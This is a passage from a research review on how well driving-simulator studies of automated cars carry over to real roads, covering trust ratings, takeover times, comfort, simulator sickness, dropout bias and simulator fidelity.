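| Right turn, giving way to a pedestrian | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Right turn, giving way to a cyclist | 8.2 | 8.2 |

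When the vehicle waited for an oncoming cyclist before passing the parked car, trust rose by half a point on the road and did not change in the simulator. This time, a direct test showed a clear difference between the two effects (p < 0.001), between 0.3 and 0.8 points based on the published statistics. The simulator therefore lacked relative validity for this comparison, and a team using only the simulator would have concluded that the cyclist did not affect trust.

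The road and simulator results differ even more for the zebra crossing. A pedestrian on the crossing lowered trust on the road, from 8.5 to 8.1, but raised it in the simulator, from 7.5 to 8.2. Parkin and colleagues attribute this to the start of the simulator drive, where the empty crossing always came first and the car's sudden acceleration and noise seemed to startle people. Trust at the empty crossing was higher on the second circuit, which supports their explanation. But the empty crossing was still the lowest-rated manoeuvre on that circuit, so surprise may not account for the whole difference.

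Ratings from the two settings disagreed significantly for all manoeuvres except the right turns. Across all seven manoeuvres, the rounded averages in the table have a correlation of −0.48, so manoeuvres rated higher on the road tended to be rated lower in the simulator. Without the empty zebra crossing, the correlation is 0.25. Seven averages are too few for a precise estimate, but the agreement is much weaker than in the New Zealand experiments on perceived risk, where ratings on a screen and on the road had a correlation of about 0.8. The New Zealand roads probably differed more in how dangerous they looked, which makes it easier to get the same ranking in both settings.

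Differences in viewpoint may explain part of the disagreement. On the campus, the drivers rode in the Wildcat while the cyclists and pedestrians watched from the pavement. In the simulator, all three groups sat inside the car. Any difference between the cyclists' and pedestrians' ratings in the two settings could therefore come from the simulator, the change in viewpoint, or both.

The drivers' ratings offer a rough check on whether viewpoint explains the mismatch, because drivers sat inside the car both times. The cyclist raised average trust in the overtaking manoeuvre from 8.0 to 8.3 among the 35 drivers with enough data from the road, but lowered it from 8.0 to 7.7 among the 41 with enough data from the simulator. The road and simulator results disagree at least as much for drivers as for the whole group, so viewpoint is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the two sets of drivers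 were not exactly the same people, and the paper gives no separate test for drivers.

The scenes also differed in that the real cyclist towed a child trailer and the real pedestrian pushed a pushchair, each with a dummy child, while the simulated ones had neither. People may rate a vehicle more favourably for waiting when a child seems to be involved.

### Why averages near 8 agree so easily

In both VENTURER trials, average trust stayed between about 7.3 and 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, whatever the vehicle did. The road averages in the table above range only from 7.8 to 8.5, so even an error of half a point is most of the difference between the least and most trusted manoeuvres.

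High ratings also leave little room for an increase. Individual ratings in the second trial had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4, so someone one standard deviation above the average gave a rating of about 9.5. If that person trusted the next manoeuvre much more, their rating could barely rise. Ratings this high can therefore hide differences between manoeuvres, and between a simulator and a car.

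People's ratings also partly reflect how much they already trust technology. Morgan and colleagues asked participants about technology in general, using statements such as "most technologies are effective at what they are designed to do". The correlation between these answers and trust in each manoeuvre ranged from 0.28 to 0.54 in the simulator and from 0.35 to 0.50 in the Wildcat. Somebody who trusts machines in general may give both the simulator and the Wildcat an 8 without judging either very closely. Many participants had volunteered through an advertisement for research on automated vehicles, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic.

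The question was also worded differently in the simulator, where researchers asked people how much they had trusted "the automated vehicle simulator" during the manoeuvre. A participant who took this literally was rating the simulator itself, which cannot hit anything, rather than an automated car.

The real vehicle, the Wildcat, was not very dangerous either. A safety driver could take control at any time. In the first trial, marshals stood around the route, staff in a control centre watched the vehicle, and participants could trigger an emergency stop themselves. For the second trial, the university closed the campus roads to the public. Participants may have been rating their trust in these precautions as well as in the software.

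### Ratings from less protected drives

Researchers can now use production cars instead of prototypes to study trust at higher levels of automation. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), 30 people with no experience of Level 3 automation tried a production Mercedes EQS with the Drive Pilot system in real traffic on a German motorway. *Acceptance and Trust* argues that real experience can differ significantly from what people report in simulators. Repeating such a drive in a simulator, with the same questions at the same moments, would be a harder test of whether the ratings match than using a campus circuit.

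Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues*, compared ratings given on a road and in a simulator at Monash University in Australia. Twenty people rated how safe various situations seemed and how willing they would be to resume control of an automated vehicle. The researchers conclude that the ratings were similar enough to confirm the simulator's behavioural validity.

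An experiment with twenty people, however, could miss a sizeable gap between simulator and real-car ratings. Even if everyone rated both, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap only if that gap were at least about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings.

Willingness to resume control is a useful addition to trust ratings because it concerns what people would do instead of how they feel. Tomasevic, Young and colleagues used it in a simulator study of Level 3 driving (*A Path towards Sustainable Vehicle Automation*). But people are still only stating what they intend to do, and they may act differently when the car approaches a junction too fast.

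The order of the two drives matters when the same people rate both. *The first impression counts* (2019) combines a simulator with a test track to study how trust in highly automated driving develops. If trust depends on early experience, a smooth simulator ride could raise people's later ratings of the real car, and a jerky one could lower them. The VENTURER trials varied the order, which balances such effects across the group, but each person's second set of ratings still depends partly on the first.

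### Two designs on a test track

People who develop displays and alarms for automated cars usually want to know which design is better, so relative validity matters most to them. Albers (2024) tested relative validity in a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*. In two nearly identical experiments, 52 people used a static simulator and 61 others drove a real car on a test track. About half of each group had an interface that followed published design guidelines closely. The rest had a poorer one with takeover requests that were harder to notice.

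Albers measured usability through questionnaires and behaviour, and concluded that the simulator had relative but not absolute validity. Albers recommends simulators for early tests but warns that problems found there will probably be worse on a track, and the takeover times show how much worse. The car made one takeover request 20 seconds before it would brake by itself, and another 6 seconds before.

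| Warning and setting | Better design | Poorer design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, simulator | 14.5 s | 15.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 20 seconds, test track | 12.2 s | 17.5 s | 5.4 s |
| 6 seconds, simulator | 4.9 s | 6.1 s | 1.2 s |
| 6 seconds, test track | 3.5 s | 9.1 s | 5.6 s |

The same design performed better in both settings, but its advantage was more than four times as large on the track as in the simulator, a significant difference (p = 0.007). The simulator therefore lacked relative validity for takeover time, at least in the strict sense. A carmaker relying on the simulator would still have picked the better design, but might have decided that the improvement wasn't worth its cost, because the benefit appeared to be about one second instead of more than five.

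First attempts to switch on Level 3 automation show a similar pattern. In the simulator, 43% of people succeeded with the better design and 35% with the poorer one. On the track, the figures were 63% and 35%. Each group had only 23 to 27 people, so these percentages are rough.

Albers does not establish why the differences were smaller in the simulator. People on the track had to cope with changing weather, occasional vehicles or animals nearby and the demands of a real car. A poor display may do much more harm when people cannot give it their full attention. If so, tests at a quiet laboratory desk might understate that harm even more.

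### Rating comfort when the simulator moves

Passengers can see whether a car gave way to a cyclist, but they have to feel its motion to judge whether it changed lanes smoothly. Albers cites a 2017 experiment on comfort in automated driving that used Daimler's moving-base simulator, which has a 12.5-metre rail. The car drove itself at 50 km/h, and 72 people rated from 1 to 7 how well six versions each of a lane change and a braking manoeuvre matched their idea of comfortable automated driving.

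Twenty-eight participants rode in a real Mercedes on a test track. Another 22 used the simulator with its car placed across the rail, which reproduced all of the sideways acceleration but only about 17% of the braking. The remaining 22 used it with the car placed along the rail, which reproduced half of the sideways acceleration and 60% of the braking. The simulator replayed accelerations recorded on the track, so a faulty model of the car's handling cannot explain any difference in the ratings.

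With full sideways motion, people in the simulator found the lane changes less comfortable than people on the track did, and the differences between the six versions did not match those on the track either (p < 0.0001). Small increases in peak sideways acceleration lowered comfort much more than they did in the real car. With half the sideways motion, there were no significant differences from the track.

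The Daimler team suggests that people underestimate their speed in front of a screen, so accelerations that would feel normal at 50 km/h feel too strong for the speed they think they are going. This fits the earlier finding that manual drivers preferred sideways motion scaled to between half and three-quarters of its real strength. The team concludes that the second set-up had absolute validity, but its groups were small and it did not run an equivalence test.

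Half the motion was better than all of it, but the experiment had no group without motion, so it cannot show whether none would be better still. At a desktop simulator, people could rate only how smooth the lane change looked. Harsh and gentle lane changes look more alike than they feel, so a desktop simulator would probably make uncomfortable driving seem more acceptable than it is. Researchers could still use a desktop simulator to study other aspects of driving style, such as how early the car starts to slow down for a vehicle ahead.

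### What professional drivers notice

Carmakers rely on test drivers' ratings to tune their steering assistance. Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025) asked in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* whether these drivers could do some of this testing in a simulator. They recruited 22 professional drivers, all men, to test two systems. One steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane, and the other constantly keeps it near the middle.

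The drivers tested both systems in a real car on a proving ground and then in a moving-base simulator in Kempten, Germany. The simulator had half a car cockpit, a 250° view and the production car's own steering system, with a motor that imitated the forces from the front wheels. It also ran the real car's control software, so it was much closer to a real car than a desktop simulator with a gaming wheel is.

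For both systems, the drivers' overall ratings of interaction, safety and performance did not differ significantly between the car and the simulator, but three of the more detailed ratings did. Drivers rated the system that prevents drifting as weaker and easier to override in the simulator, and the lane-centring system as more consistent there. Several drivers noticed that the real car steered differently on the left and right sides of the lane. Wei and colleagues think this came from the sideways slope of the real road, which they left out of the simulated one.

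The researchers conclude that the simulator had at least relative validity for these three ratings, because drivers who gave higher scores in the car also tended to give higher scores in the simulator. But this correlation shows only that some drivers tended to rate more generously than others in both places. To test relative validity, they would have needed at least two versions of each system, such as a stronger and a weaker one.

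The overall ratings may also have agreed because drivers remembered their earlier scores, rather than because the simulator was realistic. Every driver tested the real car first, so one who gave it an 8 for safety may have repeated that score for the simulator.

Drivers may also have reached similar overall ratings for different reasons. With the first system, how far the car strayed over the line accounted for 42% of the variation in drivers' sense of safety in the simulator, but none in the real car. How smoothly this system handed back the steering helped explain its overall performance rating in the real car but not in the simulator. With 22 drivers and many such calculations, some of these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, an engineer who used the simulator to find out what makes drivers feel safe might improve the wrong feature, even though the overall safety ratings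 matched.

The two VENTURER trials and the Kempten and Daimler experiments did not use desktop simulators. The Munich simulator is described only as "static", meaning that it did not move, and Tomasevic and colleagues call theirs an "automation driving simulator". Either description could fit a full cab or a desktop, so these two comparisons can't count as evidence for desktops. A desktop without a force-feedback wheel could not support the ratings collected in Kempten, because drivers could not feel how strongly the system steered. It might work better for ratings of decisions that people can see, such as giving way, though the VENTURER results show that even these ratings can fail to carry over from a full cab with a wide view to a real car.

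### Does agreement in ratings mean agreement in reliance?

People who trust an automated car equally may still behave differently if they have more to lose in one setting. A simple model shows why. Suppose a participant believes that the car will cope without help with probability p. Looking at a phone brings a benefit b if the car copes and a cost c if it does not. Someone who weighed these up would look at the phone only if

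p × b > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

Suppose that p, the participant's estimate of the probability that the car will drive safely, is 0.99. In a simulator, where a crash is only embarrassing, crashing might be 10 times as bad as looking at the phone is good. Looking is then worthwhile if p is above 0.91, so the participant looks. In a real car, crashing might be 1,000 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 0.999, so the same person watches the road. They could truthfully give the same trust rating both times. People don't make this calculation while driving, but it shows that matching ratings are compatible with different behaviour.

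Ratings and behaviour can also diverge within a single simulator. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, studied 25 drivers in a simulator with part of a car cab. The drivers went through eight near-collisions with another car, which an experimenter steered from a linked simulator. The automation worked identically for everyone, but one group was told to supervise it, as at Level 2, and the other was told only to be ready to take over on request, as at Level 3.

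Petkac and colleagues scored hand positions from 1, with both hands resting away from the wheel, to 5, with at least one hand at the top. Earlier work had linked higher hand positions to lower trust. The supervising group averaged 3.60 and the other group 2.45, a significant difference (p = 0.007). The groups did not differ significantly on two trust questionnaires. The researchers conclude that the supervising group trusted the automation less and that the questionnaires did not detect this difference.

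The supervising group may have held their hands higher simply because the researchers had told them to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers did not give the other group this instruction. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that obedience could have affected the results, but they discuss it mainly for the group that had to respond to requests.

The questionnaires don't show that the groups trusted the automation equally, either. On one questionnaire, the supervising group averaged 6.88 and the other group 8.53. The 95% confidence interval for this gap, calculated from the published test, runs from about 0.9 points higher in the supervising group to 4.2 points higher in the other. The second group may well have trusted the automation more, as their hand behaviour suggested, but the study was too small to confirm it.

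Within each group, it is just as unclear how reported distrust relates to hand position. Among people who only had to be ready, those who reported less distrust held their hands higher, although the hand scale treats higher hands as a sign of more distrust. This was the only significant correlation among several, so it may be due to chance. The experiment shows that it is hard to infer trust from behaviour that the instructions dictate.

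The trust-fall experiment from Stanford gives better evidence of a gap between ratings and behaviour, because most of the people who said they had expected the computer to handle the final emergency intervened anyway. But both experiments used only simulators, so neither can show whether the gap is wider or narrower on the road.

Albers describes an experiment that compared the behaviour of 29 people in a simulator with that of nine people in a Wizard of Oz vehicle, a car that seems automated but has a hidden human driver. While the car appeared to drive itself on a test track, its occupants interrupted their other activities to check on the driving more often than the people in the simulator did. They also relied more on the steering wheel and brake pedal to take back control. Reaction times to takeover requests did not differ. The model predicts more frequent checking when mistakes have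 more serious consequences, but nine people are too few to confirm that prediction.

In the Munich experiments, participants could play a visual search game on a screen during Level 3 driving. The share of time they spent looking at the game was equivalent in the simulator and on the track, according to an equivalence test with a margin of half a standard deviation. This does not necessarily contradict the other experiment, since someone can look up more often but more briefly and still spend the same total time on the game.

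At Level 2, where people had to keep their hands on the wheel, the difference was the opposite of what the model predicts. Two of the 52 people in the simulator received a warning for keeping their hands off the wheel too long, compared with 17 of the 61 in the real car. The real car's steering may have felt steady enough to make holding the wheel seem pointless, or its sensor may have missed light grips. Researchers therefore cannot assume that people are always less careful in a simulator, and would have to record where people look and what they do with their hands in both settings to check.

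## How do simulator sickness and dropout distort the results?

Simulator sickness is a form of motion sickness that can cause nausea, dizziness and sweating. Some participants feel so ill that they stop, and researchers usually analyse only the people who finish. If those who leave would have driven differently or trusted the car less, the results are skewed towards people who tolerate the simulator well. Using straight roads and short drives can reduce dropout, but it also excludes some of the situations that matter most for studying takeovers and trust.

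### Seeing motion without feeling it

The leading explanation is sensory conflict theory, which Reason and Brand set out in 1975. According to the theory, people become sick when the combination of signals from their eyes, inner ears and bodies doesn't match what experience has taught them to expect. Talsma (2022), in *Validation of a Moving Base Driving Simulator for Motion Sickness Research*, a master's thesis at Delft, distinguishes two forms of the conflict. One occurs when someone reads in a moving car and feels it move while looking at a still page. The other occurs when someone watches the road in a fixed-base simulator and sees motion without feeling any.

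Curves make this second conflict worse, since a real driver feels little acceleration on a straight road at constant speed. In a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the scene turns at about 3° per second at 100 km/h. In a city turn with a radius of 10 metres, it turns at about 32° per second even at 20 km/h, and a real driver would feel a sideways acceleration of about 3 m/s². City junctions should therefore cause more nausea than motorways.

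A small desktop simulator may cause less nausea than an immersive fixed cab because it gives a weaker sense of motion. The picture conflicts with the inner ear only if it makes people feel that they are moving, and it does this mainly through their peripheral vision. A single monitor leaves the still walls and desk in view, while a cab with a 180° projection hides most of them.

*A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity* (de Winkel, Talsma and Happee, 2022) combined 41 studies and converted their sickness scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Headsets, which add a delay between turning the head and seeing the picture move, averaged 0.13, about twice as much as monitors (0.06) and projectors (0.07). Neither the width of the view nor the physical layout had a significant effect. Desktops and complete cabs both averaged 0.10, but five of the seven desktop studies used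 headsets in at least some conditions, which probably raised the desktop average. In one of the statistical models, monitors in motionless simulators appeared to cause the least sickness, though the individual effects were not significant.

Researchers also adjust their experiments to limit sickness, which can hide differences between simulators. *Simulator and Scenario Factors Influencing Simulator Sickness* (2011), a handbook chapter, describes sickness as most extreme in headsets and fully immersive simulators, and adds that a motion platform does not necessarily reduce it. In *System Immersion of a Driving Simulator Affects the Oscillatory Brain Activity* (2024), both participants who dropped out because of sickness were in the high-immersion group. With groups of 11 and 10, that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

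Automated driving may make sickness worse, because people who are being driven can't anticipate the vehicle's movements as well as people who control it. In the meta-analysis, sickness averaged 0.12 in studies where participants were driven and 0.07 in studies where they drove, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.073).

### Who was left in the VENTURER trial

People dropped out of the simulator quickly in the first VENTURER trust trial. Of the 46 people Morgan and colleagues recruited, 41 completed one circuit of about 10 minutes in the fixed-base Land Rover cab, 38 completed two and 35 completed three. The dropout rate was 11% after one circuit and 24% after three. Nobody had high levels of nausea in the real vehicle, although one person stopped because they felt uncomfortable.

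The safety rules made this selection unavoidable. Participants rated their nausea from 0 to 10 after each circuit, and the researchers advised anyone who gave a rating of 5 or more to stop. This is the right way to treat volunteers, but it removes the people the simulator makes sickest.

Morgan and colleagues compared trust in the two settings using the same 37 people, so a different mix of participants cannot explain any gap in trust. But the comparison covers only people who could tolerate the simulator for at least two circuits. The researchers do not report whether people with more nausea gave lower trust ratings, so readers cannot tell how much the dropouts shifted the averages.

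### An invented example of a vanishing difference

The size of the shift depends on how many people leave and how different they are:

error in the average = share who leave × (average of those who stay − average of those who leave)

Dropout distorts the average trust rating only if the people who leave would have given different ratings from those who stay. If a quarter of the participants leave, and they would have rated their trust two points lower than the rest, the published average is half a point too high, which is as large as the effect of the cyclist in the second VENTURER trial.

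Dropout can distort the results more when a team compares two designs. Suppose 40 people ride in a simulated car that corners smoothly and 40 others ride in one that corners jerkily. In each group, 30 people tolerate the simulator well and 10 are prone to nausea. Two people drop out of the smooth-car group, and all 10 of the nausea-prone people drop out of the jerky-car group.

| Average trust, 0 to 10 | Smooth car | Jerky car |
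|---|---|---|
| 30 tolerant people | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 10 people prone to nausea | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Everyone, if nobody left | 7.75 | 7.10 |
| Those who finish | 7.79 | 7.80 |

The smooth car's true advantage of 0.65 points does not show up in the results. The team would therefore conclude that people don't mind jerky cornering, even though a quarter of them felt too ill to continue.

Dropout could bias studies of driving style. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how people want an automated car to steer, 10 of 42 participants stopped because of motion sickness, leaving 32 in the results. People who get sick easily may have the strongest preference for gentle cornering, so the study probably lost some of its most relevant participants.

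Groups can also lose people at different rates. *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults* compared people starting medical marijuana with a control group. Simulator sickness stopped 8 of 23 people in the marijuana group and 14 of 21 in the control group during the first session. This difference was not significant (p = 0.07), but only 12 people in the marijuana group and 6 in the control group completed both sessions, too few to be confident that the groups were still comparable.

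Losing only a few participants distorts the results less. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) discarded data from 2 of its 31 participants. Even if those two had scored two points lower than the rest on a 10-point scale, the average would be off by only 0.13 points. Readers can calculate this only if a paper reports its dropouts. De Winkel and colleagues recommend that researchers also report why people stopped and how sick they were at the time.

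### Why carsickness is milder in a moving simulator

VENTURER participants had more trouble in the simulator than in the vehicle, but two experiments at Delft University of Technology found the opposite. In both Delft experiments, participants looked away from the road, as people in automated cars often will.

In *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023) tested 25 people as passengers in a real car on a closed track and in a moving-base simulator that replayed the drive. The two sessions were about two weeks apart on average, and participants did Sudoku puzzles in both. Calm driving alternated with slaloms and stop-and-go driving. Participants rated their sickness every 30 seconds from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), and the ride ended if they reached 7.

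Sickness scores averaged 3.43 in the car and 1.33 in the simulator. Fourteen people stopped early in the car, and nobody did in the simulator. The researchers gave those 14 a score of 7 for the rest of the ride, so the average still included the people most affected.

People who felt sicker in the car also tended to feel sicker in the simulator. The correlation was 0.57, so simulator scores accounted for about a third of the variation in car scores. With usable data from 24 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Talsma and colleagues conclude that the simulator had relative validity and suggest that a conversion factor specific to each simulator could translate its scores into car scores. Such a factor would still predict a group's average much better than any one person's sickness.

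In *Does the testing environment matter?*, Papaioannou and Shyrokau (2026) tested 28 people in a moving-base simulator that replayed a recorded road trip. They compared them with 47 other people who had experienced the trip on the road and a recreation of it on a test track. Everyone watched sports videos on a tablet for up to 25 minutes and rated their sickness every minute on the same scale.

| Setting | People | Average peak sickness |
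|---|---|---|
| Public road | 47 | 2.74 |
| Test track | same 47 | 2.34 |
| Moving-base simulator | 28 | 1.07 |

The simulator participants were younger, averaging 22 years compared with 28, but the groups had similar scores for susceptibility to motion sickness. The difference in sickness more likely came from the motion itself. Slow swaying causes the most sickness, and a simulator platform has too little room to reproduce it. A sideways acceleration that peaks at 1 m/s² and repeats every five seconds needs 63 cm of movement in each direction, but this simulator's actuators had only 67 cm of travel in total. By a standard measure of sickening motion, the simulator delivered a dose 9 to 10 times lower than the road or track.

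The ratings did not differ significantly until the 13th minute. Papaioannou and Shyrokau suggest that simulator data might be valid up to a certain level of sickness. But sickness takes time to develop, so the early ratings may have been similar only because few people felt ill yet in any setting.

Where participants were looking can explain why the Delft and VENTURER results differ. In the VENTURER simulator, participants watched a moving picture from a motionless cab, and the real vehicle removed that conflict between what they saw and what they felt. The Delft participants looked at a puzzle or tablet, so the picture of the road hardly mattered and the physical motion made them sick.

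Someone reading a phone at a desktop simulator feels no conflict between what they see and how their body moves, because both the phone and the chair are still. In a real automated car, the same person might begin to feel ill, look up and put the phone away. A desktop simulator could therefore overstate how long people read and how unprepared they are when the alarm sounds.

Dropout could add to this error. Irmak, de Winkel and Happee (2025), in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, found that people who get sick from moving pictures also tend to get carsick while doing a visual task on the road. The people least able to read in an automated car may therefore drop out of a fixed-base simulator study.

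### What straight roads and short drives leave out

Researchers have several ways to prevent simulator sickness, but each one limits what they can study. For example, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* kept takeover requests to straight roads, which left out bends, where the lack of motion and steering force probably matters most.

Short drives leave less time for sickness to build up, but also less time for boredom, tiredness and trust to develop. After the problems in the first VENTURER trial, Parkin and colleagues offered participants water, adjusted the fans and opened the car doors between runs. They also gave participants only two circuits in the simulator, compared with three on the road, so the simulator results can't show whether trust would have changed on a third circuit.

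It is unclear how much these precautions helped. In the second trial, 110 of 134 people (82%) completed two simulator circuits, almost the same share as in the first (83%). However, Parkin and colleagues attribute the incomplete sessions to weather, availability and technical problems, so the reasons people didn't finish may have differed between the trials.

Another approach is to choose people who are unlikely to get sick. Böhle and colleagues selected only drivers with extensive experience of their moving-base simulator for their 2024 experiment on steering feedback, partly to prevent dropouts. One person still left with motion sickness, and 26 of the 30 participants were men. Experienced users may also drive differently from novices, as they did in the Nissan braking experiment.

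### Participants who feel ill but carry on

Sickness can affect the data even if nobody leaves. In the comparison of five simulators with a real motorway, sicker participants also performed worse. Sickness may have impaired their driving, or their driving may have made them sicker, since jerky steering makes the picture swing more and may bring on nausea. Talsma's thesis cites experiments in which motion sickness impaired performance during the motion, and in some cases hours or days later. A participant who goes straight from a simulator to a real car could therefore still be somewhat impaired in the car.

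There is less evidence about how simulator sickness affects ratings. A queasy participant might blame the automated car's driving and trust it less, or be too preoccupied to judge it carefully. Researchers could check for these effects by comparing nausea and trust ratings from the same circuit.

### Who is most likely to leave?

Older people seem more prone to simulator sickness, though not in every study. In *Age Differences in Visual-Auditory Self-Motion Perception during a Simulated Driving Task*, 14 of 32 people aged 65 or over (44%, although the paper reports 50%) withdrew with simulator sickness, compared with 3 of 23 people aged 18 to 35 (13%). Talsma and colleagues note that younger people tend to be more prone to sickness in real cars. A simulator study and a real-car study could therefore lose different people from the same sample.

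The evidence on sex is mixed. *Enhancing Driving Ability in Older Adults through Health Exercises and Physical Activity* cites work by Matas and colleagues that linked simulator sickness to older age, being female and a history of motion sickness. *Age-related changes in visual exploratory behavior in a natural scene setting* found that age, gender, video-game experience and course type had no significant effect on whether people felt unwell. Gamers may still cope better with a desktop simulator's controls, but this result gives no reason to expect them to be less prone to nausea.

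Experience with real cars may affect how long people continue once they feel sick. In *Effects of decades of physical driving on body movement and motion sickness*, middle-aged adults played a driving video game. People with about 30 years of driving experience got sick as often as people who had not driven for at least 15 years, and their symptoms were no worse. But among those who got sick, the drivers stopped sooner. A study with a fixed running time could therefore lose more data from experienced drivers than from non-drivers.

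## What can make findings from a cheap simulator carry over to the road?

To get more trustworthy results from a cheap simulator, a laboratory can pay for better equipment, or for more participants and a more careful procedure. Researchers disagree about which helps more. Comparisons with real cars support some inexpensive measures, such as extra practice, but several popular upgrades seem never to have been tested this way.

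### Does more realism bring more validity?

The case for realism is clearest when a driver's response depends on physical sensation or fear, because people at a desk can't feel a car drift and they know that a crash won't hurt them. *Making Driving Simulators More Useful for Behavioral Research* (Philips and Morton, 2015) supports this view with a project in which researchers recreated two roundabouts and the entrance to a small town in four simulators of widely varying cost, then compared people's driving speeds with those on the real roads. The simulators that physically resembled a car more closely also produced more realistic driving.

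But motion, one of the most expensive features, had no consistent effect in the three simulators that could move. In another report on the project, the U.S. Department of Transportation notes that drivers felt best able to stop with the motion on in one simulator and with it off in another. The four simulators differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show which features made the driving more realistic.

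De Winter, van Leeuwen and Happee (2012), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Driving Simulators*, warn against pursuing fidelity for its own sake. They accept that a crude simulator can demotivate people and produce unrealistic driving, but they point out that extra realism makes a simulator more complex and can weaken the experimenter's control. They add that some deliberately unrealistic simulations have given valid results.

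They also quote a thought experiment by Evans, who imagined a simulator consisting of a real car with a reset button that instantly undoes all damage and injury after a crash. Driving it would look and feel real, but people would know that crashing didn't matter. Evans argued that the experiments worth doing in such a car set an upper limit on what better simulators can achieve. His argument is good for fear and risk-taking, which even the most expensive simulator can't fully reproduce, but weaker for steering and braking, because the imaginary car would reproduce their forces perfectly and a desktop simulator does not.

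Van Leeuwen, Gómez i Subils and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Effects of visual fidelity on curve negotiation, gaze behaviour and simulator discomfort* that plainer graphics may improve experimental control, reduce discomfort and make results apply more widely. They tested 24 people on a track with sharp corners, using a detailed scene, a scene without textures or scenery, and one with only lane markings. People drove faster and steered more on straight stretches in the detailed scene, so plainer graphics can also change how people drive.

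*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) found that simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and produced invalid results in a third. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid. *Portobello* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the review found only 44 studies comparing a simulator with real driving, out of 21,312 publications on driving simulation.

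A larger sample cannot make up for a sensation the simulator lacks, because adding participants reduces random error but leaves any consistent distortion in place. In the Munich experiments, the better display saved about one second in the static simulator and more than five on the test track. Testing a thousand people in that simulator would have measured the one-second saving more precisely without bringing it closer to the test-track result.

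### Which improvements have road data behind them?

The table lists the main ways to improve a cheap simulator study and shows whether researchers have compared the results with those from a real car. None of these comparisons involved takeovers on a desktop simulator.

| Improvement | Compared with a real car? |
|---|---|
| Practice before the test | Yes, for manual braking in a fixed-base simulator |
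| Copying the road study's procedure | Yes, for collision warnings in a moving-base simulator |
| Wider picture | Yes, for manual driving in full cabs, with a small benefit |
| Headset | Yes, for passengers' ratings, with mixed results |
| Camera at eye height with the correct field of view | Not directly, but the geometry supports it |
| Force-feedback wheel | Not on its own |
| Seat vibration | Not on its own |
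| Long drives with rare alarms | No |
| Penalties for crashing | No |

A correct camera is worth having even without direct evidence, because it costs nothing. The camera should sit where the driver's eyes would be, about 1.2 metres above the road in an ordinary car. For a flat monitor of width w at distance d from the eyes, the correct horizontal field of view is

2 × arctan(w / 2d)

A monitor 60 cm wide needs a horizontal field-of-view setting of 46° if the participant sits 70 cm away, but 33° if they push the chair back to one metre. Researchers should therefore fix the chair in place or measure the distance for each person.

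For a force-feedback wheel, a realistic steering ratio matters more than strength, because drivers of a real car struggled with a changed ratio but not with a heavier wheel. Seat vibration gives drivers another cue to speed, but it can't push them forwards when the car brakes.

Rare takeover requests would bring experiments closer to ordinary automated driving, but they take a lot of time to study. In *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving*, each 12-minute drive contained four takeover requests, or one every three minutes. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, each of the nine requests came 30 to 60 seconds into a new session. With one request per half-hour drive, nine requests would take four and a half hours. A quicker compromise is to report each person's first takeover separately,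 since that is when they have had the least chance to learn the routine.

Some researchers try to make crashes matter by attaching money to them. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) promised participants $5 for finishing a simulated drive without an accident or traffic violation, on top of about $20 for the hour. Everyone received the bonus regardless, but they weren't told this beforehand. The experiment had no group without the bonus, so it can't show whether the money changed anyone's behaviour. Losing $5 is very different from being injured, and a penalty might make people take over when the automation is working well.

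*Your Interface, Your Control* acknowledges that crashing has no real effect on a simulator driver, but argues that participants' fast reactions suggest they took the takeovers seriously. People might also react fast because they expect an alarm, so speed alone is poor evidence of seriousness.

### Virtual reality in a moving car

The simulation can also run inside a real car. Participants wear a headset that shows a virtual road while someone else drives them along the matching real road, so they feel each bend and bump as they see it.

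In *On-road Virtual Reality Autonomous Vehicle (VRAV) Simulator*, Zou, O’Hern and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary car ride and two laboratory simulators. Their 28 participants tried all four set-ups in two sessions a week apart. The route was a one-kilometre road beside Monash University in Australia, with a roundabout and several speed humps, and took about two minutes to drive.

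In both road conditions, participants sat in the front passenger seat of a Subaru Forester, with a partition between them and the driver. In one, they looked out of the windows as usual. In the other, a headset showed a virtual car, a copy of the road and virtual hands that followed their own. A satellite receiver and motion sensors kept the virtual car moving with the real one.

In the laboratory, participants watched the same virtual drive either through the headset or on three 32-inch monitors. They sat in a car seat behind a dashboard, steering wheel and pedals, on a platform that didn't move. The monitor version was close to a desktop simulator.

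| Average rating | Real car, normal view | Real car, headset | Laboratory, headset | Laboratory, monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of physical space (out of 5) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Naturalness (out of 5) | 4.55 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Engagement (out of 5) | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.79 | 3.17 |
| Arousal (out of 10) | 3.60 | 4.32 | 4.71 | 3.03 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 12.2 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
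| Sickness (higher is worse) | 4.1 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 5.9 |
| Realism (out of 10) | not asked | 7.29 | 7.46 | 4.96 |

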